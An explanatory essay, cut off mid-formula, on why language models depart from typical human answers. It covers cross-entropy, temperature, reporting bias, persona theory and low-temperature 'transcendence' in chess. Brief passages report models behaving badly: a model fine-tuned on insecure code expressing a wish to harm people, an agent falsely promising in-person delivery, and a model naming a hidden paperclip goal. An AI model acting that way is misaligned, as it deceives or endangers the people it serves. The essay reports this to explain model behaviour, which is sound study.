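# Why language models trained on human text give answers that people would not

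## What does a language model learn, and what counts as a typical human answer?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train these models on a vast body of text, most of it written by people, so the models often answer questions more or less as a person would. But they also give answers that hardly anyone would give, for reasons that differ from case to case.

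In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on chess games between players rated 1000 or lower. It played at a rating of about 1500 because it found good moves more reliably than any of the players it had learned from. Models do less well with random numbers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding assistant, repeatedly noticed goblins in its metaphors.

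The chess is better than the people in the data could play, 42 is a good answer that appears far too often, and the goblins are odd. To understand how one kind of program produces all three, it helps to know what the model learns and what people would have said instead, though the second is harder to determine than it sounds.

### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a text that begins "The capital of Germany is". The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before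 it. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) recounts how Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did something similar by hand, choosing each word from those that follow the previous word in real English. A modern model takes account of thousands of earlier tokens instead of one word.

Suppose the corpus (the body of text used for training) contains the words "She poured herself a cup of" ten times, and the next word is "tea" six times, "coffee" three times and "cocoa" once. Training adjusts the model to lower its cross-entropy, which is the average, over all the tokens in the corpus, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Writing p for the proportions in the text and q for the model's probabilities:

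cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

With natural logarithms, a model that gives tea a probability of 0.9, coffee 0.08 and cocoa 0.02 scores 1.21. A model that gives each word a third scores 1.10, and lower scores are better. Putting most of the probability on the most common word therefore does worse here than splitting it equally among the three. The best possible score is 0.90, and only a model that gives tea exactly 0.6, coffee 0.3 and cocoa 0.1 reaches it.

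This holds in general because cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the text, which no model can change, and a gap that is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The ideal learner therefore reproduces the conditional distribution of the text, which is how often each continuation follows each opening. Zhang and colleagues build their theory on the same result, which they say assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. Neither assumption holds in real training. Almost every long passage occurs only once in a corpus, so the model has to estimate the proportions from similar passages.

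The training objective does not refer to truth. Murray Shanahan illustrates this in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) with two prompts. "The first person to walk on the Moon was" should lead to Neil Armstrong, and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" should lead to the Shire. The first answer is a fact about the world and the second a fact about a novel, but in both cases the model produces words that are likely to follow. In a later note, *Still “Talking About Large Language Models”* (2024), Shanahan says that the argument concerned the use of words like "know", and rejects some readers' interpretation that models are nothing more than word predictors. That seems right as far as it goes, because the objective determines what training rewards but not what a network has to compute to do well at it.

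### Two directions of KL divergence

The gap in the previous calculation (1.21 minus 0.90, or 0.31, for the model that overbets on tea) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Swapping p and q changes the divergence. If a model always answers "tea", the divergence is infinite with the text's distribution first, because coffee and cocoa occur in the text but the model gives them zero probability. With the model's distribution first, it is only 0.51. Now suppose a model answers in the right proportions nine times in ten and answers "gravel" the rest of the time. The divergence is then 0.11 with the text's distribution first, but infinite with the model's first, because "gravel" never occurs in that position in the text.

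D(text‖model) penalises leaving out things people write, and D(model‖text) penalises adding things they don't. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on the diffusion models behind most image generators, explains that training to minimise the first forces a model to put some probability everywhere the target has any, while minimising the second lets it concentrate on a single likely output and drop the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls these tendencies mode covering and mode seeking, respectively.

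Lowering cross-entropy means lowering the text-first version, so ordinary training strongly penalizes a model for giving too little probability to continuations people write, but only weakly penalizes it for giving some to continuations they wouldn't. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh give an extreme example, in which the model is too simple for its data. When a distribution with one peak is fitted this way to a distribution with two separate peaks, it puts most of its probability between them, on values that are barely plausible. Language models are far more flexible, so they need not fail this badly, but training pushes them in the same direction.

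### The stages of training

The last few paragraphs describe pretraining, the first and largest stage, which produces a base model. A base model continues text and needs suitable prompting to hold a conversation. Post-training is all the fine-tuning that developers do after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same prediction objective to example answers. Preference optimisation then raises the probability of answers that human or machine raters prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a reward score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Jang and colleagues report that OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released its full pipeline, went through the stages in this order. Not every developer uses all of them. For example, the public description of Mistral-7B-v0.3 includes supervised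 fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Standard reinforcement learning for language models also penalizes a model for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty is a KL divergence with the fine-tuned model as its first argument, so the fine-tuned model can stop giving many of the starting model's answers and incur only a small penalty.

In Shanahan's view, most of the account of next-token prediction still holds for tuned models. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half detests. A base model that continues "Boris Frump is a" might offer a compliment or an obscenity with equal probability. If raters have instructions to favour neutral answers, the tuned model offers something like "a well-known politician". For Shanahan, the result is still a model of human language, only "slightly skewed" towards what raters approve of.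 He wrote that in early 2023, and "slightly" is hard to reconcile with a model that answers 42 in 78% of calls, at least if post-training is largely responsible, as Jang and colleagues argue. The bland answer in his example may also be one that neither the admirers nor the detractors would have given unprompted, a point he doesn't dwell on.

### Temperature

Training fixes the probabilities, but the software that runs the model still has to choose a token from them, and developers can adjust them at that point. The commonest adjustment is temperature, written T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

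new probability of x = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.6 for tea, 0.3 for coffee and 0.1 for cocoa become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which nearly doubles cocoa's probability. As T approaches 0, tea's probability approaches 1. A University of Washington lecture gives the example of continuing "The city of Paris is". Always taking the most probable token yields "the capital of France", while sampling from the unaltered distribution can yield "accordion Tuesday gravel".

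Most answers are longer than one token, and temperature acts on each token separately. Ansari (2026) points out in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* that the formula therefore does not apply to the probability of a whole answer. Suppose a model asked to name a city gives "Rome" a probability of 0.4 and the token "San" 0.6, split evenly among ten cities that start with it. Rome is the most probable complete answer, since each of the others has only 0.06. Yet at a temperature near zero, the software picks "San" first and so ends up with one of those ten cities.

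The temperature setting may also have no effect in practice. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" to 105 models through a commercial routing service. For 47 of the models, requesting temperature 0 did not change the spread of answers. These included every Claude model in the panel and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

### What people would have said

To build *ProtoQA* (2020), a set of questions in the style of the game show *Family Feud*, researchers asked 100 people to name something that people usually do before they leave the house for work. Showering or otherwise washing accounted for 43 answers and breakfast for 30. The rest fell into smaller groups, including locking the door, saying goodbye and praying. People's answers form a distribution, so it would be strange to call any one of them *the* human answer. A typical human answer is one that a substantial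 share of people would give if asked the same question in the same setting. "Substantial" has no exact threshold and probably doesn't need one. Washing and breakfast are typical answers here, while praying is a human answer but not a typical one.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), which also uses *Family Feud* questions, defines P(y | x) as the share of people who give answer y to question x and Q(y | x) as the model's probability of giving it. Because both are probability distributions over answers, measures like KL divergence can compare them directly.

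A model's probability for a word is not quite the same sort of thing as the share of people who give that word. Psychologists who study reading have long asked people to complete sentences, and they call this share the word's cloze probability. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) notes that treating the share as a probability assumes every participant is an identical random process, which nobody believes literally. If 30 people in 100 say "breakfast", the same 30 might say it every time. So a model that gives the same answer in all 100 runs may closely resemble one person who always gives the same answer, while being very unlike a crowd. Which comparison is fair depends on the use. Someone who wants the model to stand in for a survey sample needs it to resemble a crowd.

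The typical human answer also depends on which people are asked. Parikh compared the 105 models with published norms from American undergraduates of around 2004. Asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers. Students in Cairo would presumably not have named the United States either. Wording also affects the answers. Diamond made up 30% of the models' answers to "a gemstone" and 88% of their answers to "a precious stone".

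A typical answer need not be a good one. For example, a model that matched people perfectly would be a poor random number generator, because people favor some numbers over others. Ansari cites older studies in which 1,770 people chose a number from 0 to 9, and 28.4% of them chose 7, compared with the 10% expected from a fair draw.

### Three kinds of departure

Models give some answers that no person would. Examples are the accordion and gravel of Paris, and "barometer" as a kind of weather, which Parikh got from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. The claim that no person would give an answer is the hardest to prove, because it concerns all people and the evidence covers only a few. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) uses one of the larger collections of sentence completions, which has 3,085 sentence openings with at least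 100 responses each. An answer that one person in 500 would give has about an 82% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. When Parikh took each model's most frequent answer in 14 categories, 92% of these matched something a student had said, but the other 8% could still be answers that some people would give.

Some people do give the models' other answers, but at a different rate. Oak makes up 95% of the models' answers to "Name a tree" and 31% of the students' first answers. Models can also give a common human answer too rarely. Orange was 14% of the students' first answers for a fruit, but the models gave it only 3 times in 828. The comparison is rough because the students listed as many examples as they could and each model gave a single word, but that seems unlikely to account for a gap of this size. No one could detect this kind of difference from a single reply, since "oak" and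 "42" are both unremarkable answers.

The goblins fall between these two cases. A programmer might well compare a bug to a goblin once in a career, so strictly speaking the fault is that the model does it too often. But so few people would do it in any given reply about code that even a single instance looks like something nobody would write.

Other answers are beyond what any one person knows or can do. Shanahan warns against picturing a model as the average person in the street, because it models text that an enormous population produced collectively, and it can draw on expertise in many fields at once. Such answers have a probability close to zero in a distribution over people, just as nonsense does, so telling a brilliant answer from a broken one takes an outside standard, such as a chess rating or a check of a proof. Whether an answer is beyond people also depends on how much of the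 output one considers. Any single good move by the chess model may be one that many of the weak players it learned from would have found on a good day, but none of them could have found such moves for a whole game.

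## Why does learning to predict people differ from learning to answer like one?

A model that fitted its corpus perfectly would continue any text as the people likely to have written it would. It still wouldn't give each answer to a question as often as people do, because the corpus rarely contains many people's answers to the same question. People write when they have something to tell, and they leave out what they expect the reader to know.

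### What people leave out

Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) uses the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how common things are and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" is about fifteen times as frequent as "was on time". Plane crashes get more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although Americans in 2006 had a motorcycle crash about once every 122,000 miles and a plane crash about once every 80 million.

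Part of the explanation is that people give as much information as the listener needs and no more, a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described. They rarely mention that a man has two legs, for example. People also prefer to talk about things that interest them, such as murders. Neither habit has much to do with what they believe, and anyone asked whether people breathe more often than they commit murder would answer correctly.

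*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) shows that what people write about a picture depends heavily on what they are asked to write. Paid writers captioned a fixed set of 100 photographs under one of four sets of instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a well-known collection of captioned images, 2% of captions contained a negation and 2% described what came before or after the moment in the picture. When the instructions asked for such things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. The study is about models that process images, and most of those it tests are now old, but this result concerns the human writers. They could see what was missing from the pictures but had no reason to mention it until asked. A corpus contains mostly what people volunteer, while a chat assistant mostly has to respond to requests.

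Early language models reproduced this bias and made it worse. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared real rates of human actions, from breathing to being murdered, with the scores that three models gave to the corresponding verbs. The KL divergence, which is higher when the estimates are further from the real rates, was 2.94 for plain counts of web text, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. They also had models continue short stories. After "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," one continuation from the largest GPT-2 was "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere". Almost everyone asked what happens next would say that water comes out, but a storyteller would rarely bother to write that down.

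Later models do better on at least some facts. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Colour is a reasonable test because writers tend to mention it when it is unusual. In the Wikipedia sentences that Shwartz and Choi collected, the most common colour for a banana was green. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compares colours in text with people's judgements. By most measures, the two match less well for objects with a single typical colour than for objects that come in several.

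Large models may manage this because text can imply a fact without stating it. In Gordon and Van Durme's examples, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. A model that combines enough of these hints can learn things that people rarely write down. But when Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of an image model called OpenCLIP, they found no improvement on "before" and "after" as the models and their training data grew. They suggest that colours are easier because black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, while "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

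The bias also shows up in the kinds of mistakes models make. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models separate impossible events from possible ones better than they separate likely events from unlikely ones. This is plausibly because impossible events are nearly absent from text, while unlikely ones are overrepresented. The paper also cites a finding that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the poor colour information in what sighted people say. So this gap seems to affect people too when they have to learn from language alone.

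### Finished and published text

Writers leave things out, and publishers and editors then choose among what people have written, which adds to the problem. Gordon and Van Durme report that Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge with software that draws conclusions from it, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it had on record from that time was. A language model learns from far more text, but ordinary people of the past are still underrepresented in that text. Selection also varies with the kind of publication. The sports pages, for example, make matches look more common than burglaries.

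Published text is usually finished, and it mostly leaves out the abandoned drafts and wrong turns that came before it. A textbook might print "347 × 28 = 9,716" without the working. A model that predicts the next token after the equals sign then has to produce the first digit of a result that the author may have needed half a page to work out.

People also rarely write about what they don't know. Many people asked for the capital of Burkina Faso would say that they don't know, but very few will ever publish a page saying so, and those who write about Burkina Faso mostly know its capital. A model that learns how sentences about the capital continue therefore sees a name nearly every time, which probably contributes to fabricated facts. The evidence for these last two gaps is everyday observation, not a count as it is for the omissions in captions, so their size is uncertain.

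### Predicting every writer

Even if the corpus had none of these gaps, predicting its text would be harder than imitating a person. Someone who imitates a friend knows who the friend is, but a model is given the opening of a document by an unknown writer, and the best guess about the next token depends on whether that writer is a plumber, a lawyer or a teenager. The model has to infer this from the vocabulary, spelling and other clues in the text, and it has to be able to predict every kind of writer in the corpus.

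Predicting how a story continues can require a model to track what several people are thinking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story with David writing her a lukewarm reference. To predict this, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, and also of how a writer would use both in the story.

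People are bad at predicting the next token. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In the first, 60 participants went through passages guessing each token, and saw the right one after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 56% for GPT-3. GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model even then, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

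Counting correct guesses ignores how confident a predictor was, so the second experiment estimated perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy in bits. A predictor with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Nobody can state a probability for every token in a vocabulary of 50,000, so the 54 participants saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one real and the other generated by the smallest GPT-2. They then estimated the probability that the first candidate was the real one, choosing from 11 options.

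Their choices give ratios between probabilities, which are enough to calculate the probability a person assigns to the true next word. Suppose that word is "tea" and the person's probabilities are 0.6 for tea, 0.3 for coffee and 0.1 for cocoa. Dividing each by tea's probability gives 1, 1/2 and 1/6. These add up to 5/3, and 1 divided by 5/3 is 0.6, the probability of tea. A few likely tokens make up most of such a sum, so the researchers could estimate it from about ten comparisons per passage.

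People again did worse than the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When the researchers tested the method on two models whose true scores they knew, it was off by at most half a bit per token with about 40 comparisons per passage, or a factor of 1.4 in perplexity. People and models differed by much more than that. On a similar collection of text, GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of 29 and the larger GPT-J had a perplexity of 12. Shlegeris and colleagues reject an earlier claim that people score about 12, because it came from extending a curve far beyond the weak models used to fit it.

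It is unclear exactly how much worse people are than language models at predicting text. Participants had to guess tokens, which are sometimes fragments of words, and the gap in the first experiment was considerably smaller when only whole words were counted. In the second experiment, some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and people are often bad at expressing their confidence as a number.

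Stored knowledge may explain much of the rest. One sample item is a newspaper story from Maggie Valley that breaks off after "The marketing director for the", with "Prairie" and "Hay" as the candidates. Knowing that Maggie Valley is in Haywood County, North Carolina, helps a reader choose "Hay". Few people know that, and someone can have an excellent command of English without knowing it. The result therefore doesn't show that small models understood text better than people did.

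GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text but plainly worse at writing it coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including differences between them that no reader would care about. Skill at prediction is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will answer a question as a person would.

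### The actress argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, draw a more sweeping conclusion from the same difference. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. Learning this doesn't make her drunk. Repeatedly adjusting her brain to improve her predictions wouldn't make her drunk either, because if she were drunk she might confuse one person with another and predict both worse. Training adjusts a model in a similar way, so they expect it to produce a model that can act like any of the people in its data without being much like any of them inside.

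People often predict anger by imagining themselves angry. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works because people all have the same kind of brain and can use their own as a template, but a model starts without such a template. They add that good reasoning about an uncertain event usually keeps several possibilities open instead of acting out one of them, and that even a predictor that runs a simulation needn't become what it simulates.

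This seems broadly right as an account of pretraining, but drunkenness is a convenient example because it is an impairment rather than an ability. Marks and colleagues note that a model needs to have learned how to multiply to predict the rest of a worked solution to 347 × 28. A good predictor therefore needs many of the abilities of the people it predicts, but not their impairments. It is less clear whether it also needs their values and motives, which are what Yudkowsky and Soares care about most.

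The argument also concerns what happens inside a model, and it is compatible with perfect imitation. An actress who predicted Alice flawlessly could say exactly what Alice would say. So the argument alone doesn't imply that a model will give any answer that people wouldn't. A model will do that only if its imitation is imperfect, the prompt leaves open whom to imitate, or later training rewards something other than prediction.

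### One character out of many

In a chat assistant, the model has a fixed role to imitate. Shanahan describes chat assistants as role players, because the software puts the user's question into a script in which a user talks to a knowledgeable AI, and the model supplies the AI's next line. Marks and colleagues, who count Shanahan among their predecessors, think that a model learns during pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant.

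Their best evidence is that fine-tuning can have surprising side effects. When researchers trained a model to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Training on essentially the same code didn't have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. This makes sense if training on an answer shifts the model towards the kind of character who would give it, since someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes bad code on request is only being helpful. In another case, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century.

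Yudkowsky and Soares say that further arguments are needed to show that deliberate training makes a model resemble the character it plays. Marks and colleagues offer some. Reusing a character that the model can already simulate is probably an easier way to fit the post-training data than building something new, and models seem to use many of the same internal representations for the Assistant as for characters in the pretraining text.

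An experiment by Marks and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Claude, bears on whether training a model to play the Assistant affects only what the Assistant says. They wrote a user's message saying that the user would flip a coin, then ask for help with a dice problem if it landed heads or with poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped at "it came up", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model typically split about evenly between the two, like a neutral predictor, as the actress argument would suggest. In the fine-tuned model, the Assistant's preferences affected the user's words. Perhaps learning to play the Assistant changed the underlying predictor, or perhaps the model now has preferences of its own that happen to match the Assistant's. The researchers don't claim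 to know which.

Mistakes that no person would make are harder for the persona view to explain. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then apologized and said yes. Marks and colleagues compare this to an author who means to write a sensible character but isn't skilled enough. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because it attributes human-like answers to the character and the others to poor writing. They say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a hidden message, would count against the theory, but such text would be difficult to recognize in practice.

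Some of a model's answers are wrong because they would make sense only from a person. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Other answers come from fiction. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model finished the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI takeover. Few people would give that answer about themselves, but it is fairly typical of AIs in the training text.

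A model could portray the Assistant perfectly and still give few typical human answers, because the Assistant is an odd character. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most companies specify how the Assistant should behave (cheerful, truthful, never embarrassing to the company) and leave the model to infer what sort of person acts like that. The resulting character, according to the essay, talks in a customer service voice all the time.

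### Which departures this explains

The difference between writing and answering is enough to explain why early models gave rare, dramatic events too high a probability. Because a model has to predict every writer, it has knowledge that no single person has. Role play explains the blazer example, at least roughly.

A model that predicts many people well should vary its answers about as much as they do, so something must have narrowed GPT-4o's choice for it to answer 42 so habitually. Role play may be part of the cause, since one character has fewer favourite numbers than a crowd, but it doesn't explain why training settled on 42. Role play doesn't explain the goblins any better, because programmers hardly ever write about them.

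A perfect predictor of weak chess players would make their blunders as often as they do. The chess model played better than the players, so something must have removed many of the blunders. The players didn't all make the same ones, which matters because a single model had to fit them all.

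## What happens when one model is fitted to many writers?

If half the writers in a corpus say that there are seven continents and half say that there are six, a model that fits the text well will answer "seven" about half the time and "six" the rest of the time. It won't average the two and answer "six and a half", because nobody wrote that.

The model averages the writers' probabilities, which is different from averaging their answers. Zhang and colleagues write f_i(y | x) for the probability that writer i gives answer y to question x. If k writers contribute equally, the ideal model learns

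f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y | x)

where the sum runs over the writers. Statisticians call a distribution built this way a mixture.

The two kinds of average are easy to confuse. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes several ways an imitator can outdo the people it imitates, and treats the model's answer as the average of theirs. Averaging numerical guesses helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If two people guess that a 100-metre tower is 80 and 120 metres tall, the mean is exactly right. But a model fitted to those guesses outputs 80 or 120, and is 20 metres out every time. Getting 100 from it would require averaging many sampled answers.

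An ideal model also keeps its writers separate within a longer answer. Suppose half of them are British and write "colour" and later "lorry", while the other half are American and write "color" and "truck". The model gives each spelling of the first word a probability of one half. Once it has written "colour", only the British writers could have produced the text so far, so it gives "lorry" a probability of one. Each consistent text therefore has a probability of one half overall, and the mixed texts have a probability of zero.

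### When writers do get blended

Real models fall short of this ideal, and they can produce answers that none of the writers would give. One reason is that a model with too few parameters can't represent every distinction in the text, so it gives some probability to answers in between, as a single peak does when fitted to two.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured a related effect in small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems. In one test, the corpus contained only correct solutions. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution to each problem with the total probability of a set of wrong ones. The wrong solutions received about 36% of the probability in a model with 3.5 million parameters and 0.3% in one with 86 million.

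A second reason is the way models calculate probabilities. Chang and McCallum (2022) give an example in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*. A jester wonders whether to bow first to a king or a woman, and the text stops just before the word for his choice. A good prediction would give "king" and "woman" a probability of about 0.4 each. GPT-2 instead gives "woman" 0.5, "queen" 0.2 and "man" 0.1, although there is no queen in the story.

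To see why, it helps to know that a model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers and holds another list for every word in its vocabulary. A word's score is the dot product of the two lists: multiply them position by position and add up the results. Its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The lists for the words stay the same whatever the text, and they reflect meaning. As *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) explains, the lists for "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" form a parallelogram, so that "king" minus "man" roughly equals "queen" minus "woman". It follows that "king" plus "woman" roughly equals "queen" plus "man". The scores add up in the same way, and exponentials turn sums into products:

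p(king) × p(woman) ≈ p(queen) × p(man)

If "king" and "woman" each had a probability of 0.4, their product would be 0.16. For "queen" and "man" to have the same product, their probabilities would have to sum to at least 0.8. The four probabilities would then total at least 1.6, but they can't total more than 1. With an exact parallelogram, "king" and "woman" could never both have more than a quarter. The parallelogram is only approximate, so the real limit is looser. Models later than GPT-2 also use longer lists, which probably makes such conflicts rarer.

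Zhang, Wu and colleagues (*MixCE*, 2023) argue more generally that models trained with cross-entropy tend to "over-generalize" and write text unlike people's. They got better text by adding a second cross-entropy term with the human and model distributions swapped, which penalises a model for writing things that people don't.

### Low temperature as a vote

So far the mixture explains why a model might be as varied as its writers, but not how it could be better than they are. Zhang and colleagues speak of "transcendence" when a model gets a higher average score than the best of the people who produced its data. Their first result is that a perfect imitator can't do this. Write R(f) for the average score of someone who answers with probabilities f. Because the mixture's probabilities are an average of the writers' probabilities, its score is an average of their scores:

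R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ the highest R(f_i)

If three chess players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, a model that imitates all three perfectly finds it 40% of the time, their average. This result assumes that each writer, here a chess player, is equally likely to have answered any given question.

That holds at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature favours whatever is already most probable, and as T approaches 0 the model always gives the answer with the largest total support among the writers. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote, though the winner needs only more support than any other answer and not more than half. They prove that a model beats its best writer at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, the winner of the vote does. (Their proofs use a slightly different temperature formula, but it has the same limit.)

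Imagine ten players who each find the best move 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, each makes a blunder that none of the others would make. In the mixture, the best move has a probability of 0.4 and each of the ten blunders has 0.06. At T = 1 the model plays the best move 40% of the time, just as the players do. At T = 0.5 each probability is squared before rescaling, which leaves 0.16 for the best move and 0.0036 for each blunder. The best move's share is then

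0.16 / (0.16 + 10 × 0.0036) ≈ 0.82

and as T approaches 0 the model always plays it. None of the players is any good, but the vote is perfect because they agree only when they are right.

Zhang and colleagues also prove the result when all the votes come from a single player who usually makes the best move and otherwise moves at random. A low-temperature model trained on that player's games would leave out the random moves.

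### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games people played on Lichess, a free chess website, between January and October 2023. They trained separate models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The games were strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", which the models learned to predict one character at a time. The data included no pictures of the board and no rules. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

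At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap at any temperature.

For the model capped at 1000, the average improvement per move was fairly small. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 22.6% of the time at T = 1 and 29.6% at T = 0.001. By Stockfish's estimate, the average chance of winning rose from 37.8% to 40.0%. It changed little in most positions but rose by more than five percentage points in some. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, so a model that avoids some of those blunders could gain a lot of rating points from a few moves.

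In the ten-player example the vote always finds the best move, but here it did so less than a third of the time. Some of the other moves were probably nearly as good, but the players must also have made many of the same errors. The vote is also partly a figure of speech, because after about move 15 almost no position appears in the data, and the model has to estimate what players of this kind would do.

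Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed to exceed its cap because its data were less diverse. They say a 1000-rated player is like "a noisy 1500 rated player", but a 1500-rated player isn't like a noisy 2000-rated one. They measured how varied people's moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found the most variety in the data capped at 1000 and the least in the data capped at 1500. This fits the theory, but they compared only three datasets, and common positions come mostly from the opening and the endgame. The first two models also both reached about 1500, so a model of this size, trained in this way, may not be able to play much better than that on any data.

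Zhang and colleagues found some evidence outside chess. They gave questions about Wikipedia passages to several language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, and the models answered better at lower temperatures. This shows that low temperature removes errors, but the experiment didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, could make that comparison because they simulated the writers. They took a large network of facts and replaced the names with invented ones, so that GPT-2 couldn't have learned the facts beforehand. In one experiment, each writer had the right answer for 20% of the facts and a random wrong answer of the same type, such as the wrong country, for the rest. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on ten million short paragraphs by 100 of these writers. When it always chose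 the most probable token, it completed more than 80% of the facts correctly. At T = 1, its accuracy stayed close to the 20% that each writer knew. The experiment confirms that a real network can carry out the vote when errors are independent, but it doesn't measure how often people's errors are independent, because the simulated errors were made that way by design.

### Writers who know different things

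People also differ in what they know. In another proof, Zhang and colleagues assume that each writer is perfect in one area and answers at random in all the others. Suppose there are ten such writers, each with a different area, and 20 possible answers to each question. The writer who knows the answer contributes 0.1 to its probability, and the other nine add 0.045 by guessing, for a total of 0.145. Because the guesses are spread evenly, each wrong answer has a probability of only 0.045. At T = 1, the model is right 14.5% of the time, which is also each writer's accuracy across all ten areas. At T = 0.5, it is right about 35% of the time, and as T approaches 0, its accuracy approaches 100%.

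People who don't know something rarely guess so evenly. If the question is the capital of Australia and each of the nine says Sydney three times in ten, then Sydney has a probability of 0.27, much higher than Canberra's, and a low temperature makes the model worse.

Specialists can still help if they do most of the writing about their own subjects. A lawyer might answer 90% of legal questions and 30% of plumbing questions correctly, while a plumber might do the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each would score 60%. If each wrote half the text on each subject, a model imitating them at T = 1 would also score 60%. But if each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, the model would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, better than either of them, even without lowering the temperature. Zhang and colleagues rule this out in their proof by assuming that every writer is equally likely to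 answer every question.

Abreu and colleagues give a condition that any such case with two writers, a and b, must meet:

average over questions of [(score of a − score of b) × (share of a − share of b)] > 0

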